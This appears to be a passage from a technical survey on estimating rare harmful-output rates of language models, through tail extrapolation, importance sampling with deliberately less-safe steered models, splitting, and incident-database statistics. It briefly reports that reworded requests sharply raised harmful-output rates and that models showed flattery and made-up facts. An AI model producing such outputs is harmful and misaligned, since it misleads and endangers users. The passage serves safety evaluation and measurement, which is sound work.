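Zhou repeated the logit analysis at five thresholds, from the 95th percentile to the 99th. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the four gates other than stability, with values of ξ that differed by 0.139 and intervals that did not overlap. No pair passed at any other threshold. The result failed the stability gate because Qwen's estimate was not steady within two percentiles.

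Most of the variation in the estimates of ξ across thresholds is probably second-order bias, although Zhou describes it as noise. As the threshold rose from the 70th percentile to the 98.5th, the estimates for Qwen had a standard deviation of 0.17, while the sampling error of a single estimate rose from about 0.01 to 0.05. Sampling error that small cannot produce so much variation, so the shape of the tail must have changed with the threshold. Some of the thresholds are low enough to include the body of the distribution, where a GPD should not be expected to hold.

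A second risk score failed for a different reason. Zhou rescored the completions by their average token loss, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. This score has no upper limit, yet the GPD failed the fit test for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. The highest scores belonged to unusual text such as stray JavaScript, leftover end markers and stilted instructions. None of these examples is harmful, which matters more for estimating a harm rate than the poor fit does. Zhou concludes that the tail mixes several kinds of text and that a transformation would not fix the poor fit.

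### How strong the negative result is

In the final comparison, at the 99th percentile, only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough to pass the first two gates. Their ξ values differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou therefore rejected the claim that ξ adds information about these models.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The top 1% of 30,000 completions contains about 300 exceedances, fewer than the 500 that the sample-size gate requires. The difference of 0.095 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the true difference could be zero or 0.2. The stability gate also cannot be fully applied at the 99th percentile, because it requires an estimate at the 101st percentile, which does not exist. Zhou chose the logit scale and this threshold after seeing the data, and acknowledges that similar choices could produce a false positive in another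 study. The study shows how tail estimates go wrong more convincingly than it shows that the models' tails have the same shape.

### The sample-size formula and what it leaves out

For a fit without second-order bias, the variance of each estimate of ξ is (1 + ξ)² divided by the number of exceedances n. The variance of the difference between two models is twice that. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ if Δ is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which requires

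n ≥ 2 × 2.80² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

With ξ near zero, this gives:

| Difference in ξ to detect | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, using the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

The scale also affects the sample size needed. Zhou planned the sample for ξ near zero, but on the probability scale the estimates of ξ were around 0.9. At that value, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ would take about 5,700 exceedances per model.

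Zhou's decision rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with roughly 1,500 exceedances per model, pairs whose true shapes differed by 0.10 passed the rule less than half the time, and the pass rate reached 80% only for differences of about 0.15. The simulated scores followed a GPD exactly, so the simulations, like the formula, leave out second-order bias.

Suppose one model's logits have a normal tail and another's have an exponential tail, so both have a limiting shape of zero. A fit to the top 5% would still give a shape of about −0.13 for the normal tail and zero for the exponential tail. With 1,570 exceedances per model, a significance test would almost always detect a difference between the two shapes. More prompts would make the difference look more significant, because the bias at a fixed percentile does not shrink as the sample grows.

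The gates might not catch this error. Moving the threshold from the 93rd percentile to the 97th changes the normal tail's fitted shape only from −0.15 to −0.12, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. The fitted GPD also stays so close to the normal curve above the threshold that 1,570 exceedances would rarely fail the fit test. A stability check can detect bias that changes quickly with the threshold, but when ρ is zero, as it is for normal scores, the bias changes so slowly that a biased estimate can pass the check.

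### Ceilings and bends in real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much the tails of five scores bend in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They kept only the first English message of each conversation. The first two scores were the length of the reply and Detoxify's toxicity rating. The next two were the mean and the sum of the token losses that the small model Qwen3-0.6B assigned to the reply. The last was the log probability that Qwen3-0.6B would begin its own reply with one of 38 offensive words.

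They drew random test and deployment sets from these conversations, forecast the worst deployment score from the top ten test scores, and averaged the errors. The deployment set was always ten times as large as the test set. If the tails were straight, the rank term would make the average error 0.79 units of q′ for every score and every test size. The actual averages were:

| Score | m = 1,000 | m = 5,000 | m = 25,000 |
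|---|---|---|---|
| Average token loss | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Reply length | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Toxicity | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Offensive first word | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
| Total token loss | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

With 5,000 test conversations, the averages ranged from −0.66 to +2.46. In the row for offensive words, the forecast was too low with small test sets and too high with large ones, so an evaluator who learned the direction of the error from small tests could correct a larger test in the wrong direction.

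For reply length, toxicity and offensive words, a large positive error remained after subtracting the rank term and the estimated curvature term. At m = 5,000, it was 2.36, 7.80 and 3.37 units respectively. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these scores have ceilings just beyond the test data. The top ten of 5,000 scores lie at depths of about 6.2 to 8.5, while the worst of 50,000 lies near 10.8. If the scores level off between those depths, the fitted line keeps rising and the forecast is too high. This would resemble the earlier result for uniform scores, whose hard ceiling left a remainder of 5.65 units.

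Toxicity scores plausibly have a ceiling, since Detoxify gives very different texts almost the same top score. Removing the formal limit at 1 may not remove this ceiling. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the elicitation-score transformation to the toxicity ratings, the hazard rate still rose near the top, as it does for a bounded score.

The evidence for ceilings is otherwise mixed. The three scores' errors changed unevenly with the size of the test set, and Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that these changes are too large to confirm the explanation. Drawing conversations without replacement, so that none appeared twice, also affected the results, reducing the average error for reply length from 1.85 to 0.96 units.

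They also could not separate the curvature term from the remainder. The curvature term depends on q″ at the depth log m, which they estimated by fitting a parabola to the scores within a chosen distance of that depth. For reply length, a distance of 0.25 gave a curvature term of −4.71 and a remainder of +5.75, while a distance of 1.0 gave +2.48 and −1.55. A narrow window contains too few scores to measure a second derivative well, and a wide one averages over depths where the bend may differ. Because the remainder is what is left of the total error, any error in the curvature term changes the remainder by the same amount in the opposite direction. The sum barely changed, so the total effect of the tail's shape is much better established than how that effect divides between a bend near the data and a ceiling further out.

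Average token loss gives the clearest sign of second-order bias. With 5,000 test conversations, increasing k from 10 to 500 raised the average error from +1.13 to +6.65 units. (The k = 10 figure differs from the one in the table because this experiment drew conversations without replacement.) The rank term alone would make the error slightly negative at k = 500, as happened with reply length, where the error fell to −1.51. For token loss, fitting the line to the top 500 scores instead of the top 10 brought in a part of the tail with a different slope.

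A tail with a constant negative shape would also produce larger errors as k increased, but with k and R fixed, its error in units of q′ would be the same for every test size. The error for token loss fell from 1.71 to 0.60 as the test set grew from 1,000 to 25,000 conversations. Second-order bias would make the error grow when the fit includes less extreme scores and shrink when the fitted scores are rarer, as observed. However, there were only three test sizes. The average error at the largest is also below the 0.79 expected from a straight tail, so other factors probably affect the error too. Token loss is also a poor measure of harm, as the stray JavaScript among Zhou's highest scores shows.

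## Estimating severity tails from incident records

Unlike scores such as token loss, records of real incidents directly describe reported harms. But they usually don't include the number of uses, as red-team data does, and they omit unreported harms.

### Counts and severities

Without the number of uses, an analyst can still estimate how often severe events occur per year:

events per year above x = (events per year above u) × P(X > x | X > u).

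The first factor is a count and the second is the severity tail, which the analyst can fit with a GPD or a Pareto curve. Suppose a database gains 20 events a year with losses above $1 million, and the tail above that level is Pareto with ξ = 0.5. The expected number of events above $100 million is then 20 × 100^(−2) = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%.

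The first factor implicitly includes the number of uses, so if use doubles and nothing else changes, the number of severe events doubles too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimates exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur, separately from harm. It treats the total in incident databases as a lower bound on the true harm.

The annual count of AI incidents is rising quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's figures of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The three-year average is 248, but if the count kept growing by about 55% a year, it would reach about 560 in 2026. A forecast based on the average would then be too low by more than half, even if the estimate of the severity tail were perfect. The counts alone also do not distinguish growth in harm from growth in use or reporting.

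### How selective reporting bends the tail

People are more likely to notice severe incidents than mild ones. Suppose the true severities have the tail x^(−2) for x above 1, so that ξ = 0.5, and a database records an event of size x with probability 1 − 1/x. The database then records half the events of size 2 and 99% of those of size 100.

The density of the true severities is 2x^(−3). Multiplying by the recording probability gives 2x^(−3) − 2x^(−4), and integrating from x upwards gives a recorded tail proportional to

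x^(−2)(1 − (2/3)/x).

The true tail is exactly Pareto, so the second term comes entirely from the reporting. It is negative, which makes the Hill estimate too high. Averaging the log ratios above a threshold u gives

ξ_Hill = (1/2 − (2/9)/u)/(1 − (2/3)/u),

which is 0.58 at u = 2. Missing small incidents therefore make the tail look heavier than it is.

The next table shows a Weissman forecast of the number of events above 100. It assumes that 3,000 events occurred and the database recorded 1,000 of them, and it leaves out sampling error.

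| Threshold u | Recorded events above u | Hill estimate | Forecast divided by true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.583 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 104 | 0.526 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 28 | 0.512 | 1.04 |

At u = 2, the forecast is twice the true number, even though the database has missed a third of the events above the threshold. For events above 1,000, the forecast would be four times the true number. Raising the threshold to 10 removes most of the bias but leaves only 28 events, which gives the Hill estimate a standard error of about 0.10.

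A GPD would do better on these records because the second term fades at the rate that the GPD allows for (ρ = −ξ), which makes the leading bias in its shape estimate zero. This depends on the reporting pattern. If the recording probability were 1 − 1/x², the second term would fade faster, and a GPD fit would make the tail look slightly too light, while the Hill estimate would still make it look too heavy.

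Raising the threshold does not remove the error from some kinds of selective reporting. Suppose the true tail falls as x^(−2), so the true shape parameter is 0.5, and the probability of recording an event is √x/100 for all sizes up to 10,000. The recorded tail would then fall roughly as x^(−1.5) over most of that range. The Hill estimate would be close to 0.67 at every threshold well below 10,000, so a threshold-stability plot would be flat and would not reveal the error. If the database instead recorded one event in ten regardless of size, the estimated shape would be right, but the event count would be ten times too low.

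Better reporting can also look like a change in the harms themselves. If the database in the first example began to record every event, the Hill estimate at u = 2 would fall from 0.58 to 0.50, and an analyst might conclude that severe incidents had become relatively rarer.

### Cut-offs, delays and missing large events

A sharp reporting cut-off is less of a problem. If a database contains every loss above $100,000 and none below, the tail above any higher threshold is unaffected. It becomes a problem when the cut-off and the severity use different measures. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, describe a commercial database with 1,579 breach-related losses above $100,000. An analyst who measured those breaches by the number of stolen records would face a gradual cut-off, because a breach of few records may or may not cost $100,000.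 Legal reporting rules for AI could have the same effect. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that high reporting thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 contribute to severe undercounting.

Reporting delays mainly affect the number of recorded events. Among breaches added to a public database in the second half of 2012, Wheatley and colleagues found a median delay of 49 days between event and entry, but a tenth took more than 570 days. They found no apparent relationship between delay and size in the 2011–2012 data. If that holds generally, records for the latest years will contain too few events but roughly the right mix of severities.

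Records can also lose the largest events. Imagine that each company settles claims privately once they exceed some limit, and the limit varies from company to company. A loss X then becomes public only if it is no larger than the company's limit Y. Statisticians call this random right truncation. If X and Y are independent and have heavy tails with shapes ξ_X and ξ_Y, the public losses have the shape

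ξ_X ξ_Y/(ξ_X + ξ_Y),

which is always lower than ξ_X. With ξ_X = 0.6 and ξ_Y = 1.4, an ordinary Hill estimate would tend to 0.42.

Haouas, Necir and Brahimi (2016), in *Estimating the second-order parameter of regular variation and bias reduction*, start from a version of the Hill estimator that takes a weighted average of log ratios instead of a plain one. A large loss gets more weight if few of the recorded companies had limits high enough for such a loss to become public. This corrects for the truncation but leaves second-order bias, so they estimate the second-order parameter ρ from the truncated data and subtract the leading bias.

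In their simulations with ξ_X = 0.6 and about 70% of losses observed, the correction reduced the bias from 0.072 to 0.020 and the typical error from 0.173 to 0.123 when there were 500 original losses. With 100 original losses, the typical error barely changed (0.259 before and 0.263 after). This was an easy case because ρ was −2.4, so the tail approached its limiting form quickly. The method needs the limit Y for every recorded loss, which a database built from news reports would rarely contain. It also requires the limits Y to have a heavier tail than the losses, so that enough large losses remain visible.

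Insurance claims have a related problem because a policy's deductible hides small losses and its limit caps large ones (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*). Losses above the limit stay in the data at less than their true size, which makes the tail look too light.

### Many incidents from one cause

If one faulty update to a widely used model harms customers of a thousand companies, a database could record that as one incident or a thousand. Treating a thousand such records as independent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

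Henderson and colleagues used a language model to group more than 5,000 cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by common cause, which gave just over 150 events with at least two victims each. The events average about 33 claims, so an analyst who treated the claims as independent could report a standard error almost six times too small. The team checked 600 claims manually and found four labelling errors.

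They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available that year. The fitted tail falls as x^(−0.74), which corresponds to ξ = 1.35, so events ten times larger are 5.5 times rarer. (One of their equations has −1.74 instead of −0.74, but the 5.5 is correct.) They estimate that an event as large as the 2023 attack on the file-transfer software MOVEit occurs every 4.2 years on average, one ten times larger every 28 years, and one a hundred times larger every 206 years.

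The last figure is very uncertain. It is an average over 10,000 resampled datasets, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and a few datasets with extremely long return periods raise it. Multiplying 4.2 years by 5.5 twice gives only 127 years.

Henderson and colleagues compared the forecast with past catastrophes. The fit implies about one event in 28 years that is ten times as costly as MOVEit, but the historical list contains nine since 1998. They argue that most of the listed losses date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost more than MOVEit. The forecast may still be right for present conditions, but the check is weak if the period and the benchmark can be changed to match the forecast.

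Even separate events can cluster in time. For US hacking breaches of more than 10,000 records, Wheatley and colleagues found that the variance of the half-yearly count rose from 2 to 3.5 times its mean between 2005 and 2017. If the events were independent, the variance would equal the mean. A ratio of 3.5 makes the standard error of an estimated event rate 1.9 times as large as it would be under independence.

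### No tested tail for AI incidents

No published study appears to have made a sound extreme-value fit to the severity of recorded AI incidents, so there is no tested estimate of ξ for them and no evidence about the size of the estimate's second-order bias.

The available severity data are poorly suited to a GPD fit, which needs meaningful distances between severities. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language-model classifier to rate harms from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), based on reports in the AI Incident Database. If each step on this scale meant ten times as much harm, fitting the harms would give a much heavier tail than fitting the ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses the ratings of 1,498 incidents to measure how concentrated harm is among them, which does not require extrapolating to worse incidents.

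Small samples are another obstacle. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the count of autonomous-vehicle incidents with a severity-weighted total, using a dataset of only 75 incidents. The count had stabilised while the weighted total seemed to rise, but the evidence for the rise was weak (p = 0.078).

Monetary losses would be easier to fit, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that systematic insurance claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist, so it assumes severities from scenarios. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses a GPD. In its warehouse robot example, the time to pick an item usually follows a distribution estimated from non-AI robots, but with a small probability ε it follows a heavy-tailed GPD. Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ, so the tail reflects their judgment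 until data on actual failures are available.

### Near-collisions on the road

Driverless-car research comes closer to a tested method, and the exposure, distance driven, is known. The analyst calculates how close a car came to a collision at each moment, fits a distribution to the tail of this threat measure, and extrapolates to the value at which a collision occurs or becomes unavoidable.

Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, compared time to collision, which estimates how soon the car would hit the vehicle ahead, with measures of the effort needed to avoid a collision, such as the braking required as a share of the braking available. When that share passes 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. The measures of effort gave much more credible collision rates. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for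 Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, likewise report that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions.

In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson tested the method on 250,000 km of driving by human test drivers. With no collisions in that distance, the rule of three would show only that the rate was probably below one per 83,000 km. They instead extrapolated from near-collisions and found the estimate reasonable compared with national-style crash statistics for rear-end collisions.

 

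The estimate depended on the threshold. When Åsljung and colleagues fitted only a few of the most extreme events, the test drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung considers this plausible because the drivers were trained. Training may explain the result, but second-order bias would also make the estimate change with the threshold, and statistics on average drivers cannot distinguish between these explanations. A stronger check would compare the forecast with later collisions in the same group of cars.

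The test also provides little information about failures specific to automated driving. Åsljung gives the example of a vision system that fails to classify an object because its training data contained nothing similar. If the threat measure relies on the same sensors and software, the car could drive straight at the object without registering a near-collision.

More recent work uses data from newer vehicles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fits an extreme value model to the shortest time to collision between pairs of vehicles in Waymo sensor data. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of threshold and estimates the mean time between failures from Volvo field data. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and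 colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for reducing road testing and concludes that none can fully replace it.

### Two forecasts of data breaches

Tail estimates for data breaches can be checked against later records. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 personal records each, reported worldwide between January 2007 and April 2015. To test whether breaches had a maximum size, they fitted a GPD to the logarithms of the sizes. They chose a log threshold of 15.5, or about 5.4 million records, where the estimated maximum had roughly levelled off. Fifty breaches were above this threshold.

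With a constant maximum breach size, the estimate of ξ was −0.61, with a standard error of 0.18. In the best-fitting version, the maximum grew over time and the estimate was −0.78. The maximum was estimated at about 200 million records in 2015 and was expected to grow by half within five years. The total number of breached records was also expected to double, from two billion to four billion.

The 2019 study's data cover only US organisations and end in September 2017, yet they include one breach of 3 billion records, ten times the maximum forecast for 2020. The breaches in the data total more than 10 billion records. The two datasets differ, and some of these breaches may have happened before the forecast and come to light afterwards. Uber's breach of 57 million records, for example, happened in October 2016 but became public only in November 2017. Even so, the fitted maximum poorly predicted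 the size of the breaches that would soon be recorded.

As with the temperatures in Kelowna, later events exceeded a limit that had been statistically significant. The estimated maximum had also been close to the largest breach already observed.

The tail was also getting heavier. The 2015 study estimated that the Pareto exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which would raise ξ from about 1.8 to 2.7 if the tail has no maximum. In the later US data, hacking breaches above 10,000 records became 8% more frequent each year, and those above a million 19%. Pooling old and new years can therefore understate the current risk, because the older years had lighter tails. Using only recent events reduces this problem but adds noise, since a Hill estimate from 50 events has a standard error of about 14%. AI developers may replace a model within months, which leaves even less time to collect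 comparable incidents.

In mid-2018, Wheatley and colleagues made a new forecast of how many records hackers would steal in the US in the last six months of that year. They combined a growing, clustered event count with a Pareto tail that started at 10,000 records, had an exponent of 0.35 and was truncated at 10 billion. The median forecast was 0.5 billion records, with a 10% chance of more than 5.4 billion.

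They later gave the observed total as about 4.5 billion and called it close to the median, but it is nine times the median, so either the figure or the description must be wrong. Both 0.45 and 4.5 billion fall within the forecast's range, which is so wide that one half-year can hardly test the forecast.

The average forecast, 1.6 billion records, also depends heavily on the assumed maximum. With an exponent of 0.35, raising the maximum from 10 billion to 100 billion records would multiply the average by about 4.5. Wheatley and colleagues describe the natural maximum as in the tens of billions. A Pareto tail with a maximum fitted the recent breaches no better than a log-normal tail without one.

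## When to extrapolate and when to sample differently

An analyst of data breaches cannot rerun history to observe more of them, so extrapolation is often the only option. An AI evaluator can run the system again, and can sometimes change how it runs so that rare failures become common. Extrapolation therefore has competitors in AI testing, and each can go wrong in a different way:

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | What it can miss |
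|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | The tests are independent draws from the deployment population | About 3/p clean tests to rule out a harm rate of p, and over 100 times as many to measure it to within 10% | Failures rarer than about one in m |
| Importance sampling | A modified model or input source produces every important kind of failure reasonably often | Access to exact probabilities, and usually to the model's weights | Failures that the modified source rarely produces |
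| A parametric model of all queries | One family of curves describes ordinary and extreme scores alike | Little beyond the m scores | A tail that differs from the bulk |
| Tail extrapolation | The top k scores are already close to the limiting shape | Enough high scores to fit | A bend beyond the data, or a kind of failure too rare to appear in the sample |

### What a clean benchmark is worth

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the harm rate. Kaur asks a different question, which is how far a clean result should move someone who is unsure whether the harm rate is p or half of p. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

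[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

With 520 prompts and p at one in 1,000, the factor is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 44%. Solving for n gives the number of clean tests needed to reduce the odds by a chosen factor:

| Reduction in the odds | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
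| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a release is safe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the bottom row.

Kaur assumes that a developer can feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. Under that limit, no fixed benchmark can even halve the odds once p falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that larger benchmarks are the wrong remedy for harms that rare, without claiming that any particular catastrophic harm is. The limit is debatable, since Angell and colleagues generated more than three million outputs per model. But those outputs answered only 313 requests, and Kaur's limit applies to roughly independent trials, which are much harder to produce in bulk. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous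 Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the same problem as a test of whether a model's rate is below a stated safety threshold, and add a sequential version of the test.

A more discriminating test can replace a large number of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign finds a harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign, meaning one that finds no harm, then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Achieving the same reduction with benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign instead found a harm in 85% of acceptable models, five clean campaigns would divide the odds by only 7.6. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations. Measuring the 90% figure for a real campaign would require a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and developers almost never report such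 a measurement.

### Making failures common

Importance sampling draws outputs from a source in which failures are common, then reweights them to recover their probability under the original model.

Suppose a model answers a query with harmful reply A, harmful reply B or a refusal. The evaluator builds a less safe version of the model and samples 100 outputs from it. The evaluator then weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one.

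| Reply | Probability, original model | Probability, less safe model | Weight | Typical count in 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0009 | 0.4 | 0.00225 | 40 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | not needed | 50 |

The estimated elicitation probability is the sum of the weights divided by the number of outputs:

(40 × 0.00225 + 10 × 0.001)/100 = 0.001.

This is the correct value, with a standard error of about 11%. Reaching the same precision by counting failures in the original model would take about 89,000 outputs.

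The estimate is unbiased only if the less safe model can produce every harmful output that the original can, which is called the coverage condition. Angell and colleagues state it for all outputs, although harmless outputs contribute nothing to the sum.

An evaluator can satisfy the condition and still get a bad estimate. Suppose the original model gives harmful replies A and B with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0009, while the less safe model gives A half the time and B once in 100,000 outputs. About 99.9% of samples of 100 outputs contain no B and give an estimate near 0.0001. The rest usually contain one B, with a weight of 90, and give an estimate of about 0.9. The average over all samples is correct, but almost every evaluator would get an estimate ten times too low, with a reported standard error of only 10% of that estimate. Extrapolation has the same problem when a dangerous kind of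 query is too rare to appear in the test sample.

### The tail of outputs for one query

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the outputs a model might give to a fixed request. They make a less safe model by adjusting the original's internal activations, then bring it closer to the original by either blending the two models' probabilities at every token or using the less safe model only for the opening tokens. They choose these settings on a tenth of the requests and use the same less safe model for every request.

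Blending guarantees coverage, but the upper limit on the weights grows exponentially with output length. If the original model supplies half of each token's probability, the largest possible weight is 2 for one token and 2^100 for 100 tokens. Choosing one of the two models at random for the whole output would cap every weight at 2.

In tests, 1,000 outputs from the less safe model generally gave the same answer as 10,000 from the original. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than counting, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The reduction was larger for rarer behaviour. For example, on queries that invited flattery or made-up facts, the method helped more with flattery, which was less common.

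Counting could check these estimates only for requests where 10,000 outputs from the original model included at least one harmful one. Importance sampling matters most for the requests this left out. Some estimates are far too small to check by counting, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. A value that small could mean that the model is very safe on this request, or that the less safe version rarely fails in the way the original does.

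Rewording the request raised that estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and the estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. They checked the worst rewordings by drawing 100 outputs for each from the original models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording. The harm rate depends on how users phrase their requests, so a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to it.

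To forecast the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues used the distribution of estimates across the queries they had tested. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the probability that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

This formula produced the accurate forecasts mentioned earlier, which used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to predict the other 70%. The queries came from only 309 requests, with 25 rewordings each. The chance that none of a request's rewordings landed in the evaluation set was 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500, so the deployment set contained almost no new requests. Holding out whole requests would have been a harder test. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest evaluation estimate, however large n is, so forecasting beyond that point still requires a fitted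 tail.

Two other methods do not need a separate, less safe model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to steer sampling towards rare outputs using a score for the finished text, and tests this on the readability of stories written by a small model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the original model and shifts the sampling budget towards promising partial outputs during generation.

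### The tail of inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) provided the starting point for much of this research in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, but they studied a different tail. They estimated the probability that an input drawn from a specified distribution would make a model choose a particular token. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

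They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs, too few to estimate these probabilities by counting.

Two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that triggered the token. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The other split each internal state into two parts and treated them as independent, so 65,536 states gave 4.3 billion combinations. It did better than the normal fit but worse than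 importance sampling.

Importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the hash as a random number gives the right probability immediately.

The ranking of methods also depends on the relative cost of overestimates and underestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

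p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so each method's results were first adjusted with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. A real evaluator would not have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to weight underestimates than overestimates. They also tested a new estimator on the same kind of small model. When the penalty weighted both errors about equally, the new estimator beat the method that recombines internal states on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When the penalty weighted underestimates much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to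 overestimate.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu's estimator uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that needs only a model's replies, not its weights or token probabilities. It estimates a tail across prompts, and its risk scores are the length and repetitiveness of the reply.

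One of their estimates shows the steps. They sent 1,000 random prompts to Qwen3-14B and kept the 100 with the most repetitive replies, which scored at least 0.382 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that took the score below 0.382, until they had a new set of 1,000. The top tenth of that set scored at least 0.566, and the top tenth of the next set at least 0.646. In the last set, 41% reached the target of 0.99. The estimated probability is therefore

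0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 4.1 in 10,000.

This took 3,700 model calls. Counting with the same number of calls would have found only one or two such replies on average.

The method also worked on two commercial models. Under one distribution of prompts, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude.

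These figures apply to 40-token strings that a random procedure selects with the help of a small surrogate model, not to prompts from real users. Replacing the surrogate changes the population of prompts, and so changes the result. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong reply was 55% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.9% with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues describe their distributions as controlled references for comparing models, and warn against reading the results as deployment rates.

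In four checks, the average estimate from repeated splitting runs agreed with direct counting. No accuracy is claimed for much rarer events, and tied scores can bias the estimates. Splitting also relies on moderately bad replies to lead towards severe ones. If one exact phrase triggers a failure and every similar prompt gets a normal reply, there are no moderately bad replies to guide the search towards that phrase.

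### Extrapolating from a less safe model

An evaluator with a less safe version of a model can also extrapolate from that version to the original. The evaluator generates each token from a blend of the two models' scores, giving the original a weight of α. Failures are common when α is small. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several small values of α, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1, which is the original model.

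Suppose the failure rates at α = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are 10%, 3.2%, 1% and 0.32%. The line forecasts a rate of 0.01% for the original model. No limit theorem justifies this line, and it can bend for the same reason that a tail does. If the models also fail in another way, at a rate of 0.05% for every blend, the measured rates barely change and the forecast rises only to 0.013%, but the original model's true rate would be 0.06%, almost five times the forecast.

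### Assuming a whole distribution

A parametric model estimates the tail from every score, including the ordinary ones. One such model, the log-normal baseline of Jones and colleagues, was less accurate on average than their Gumbel-tail forecasts.

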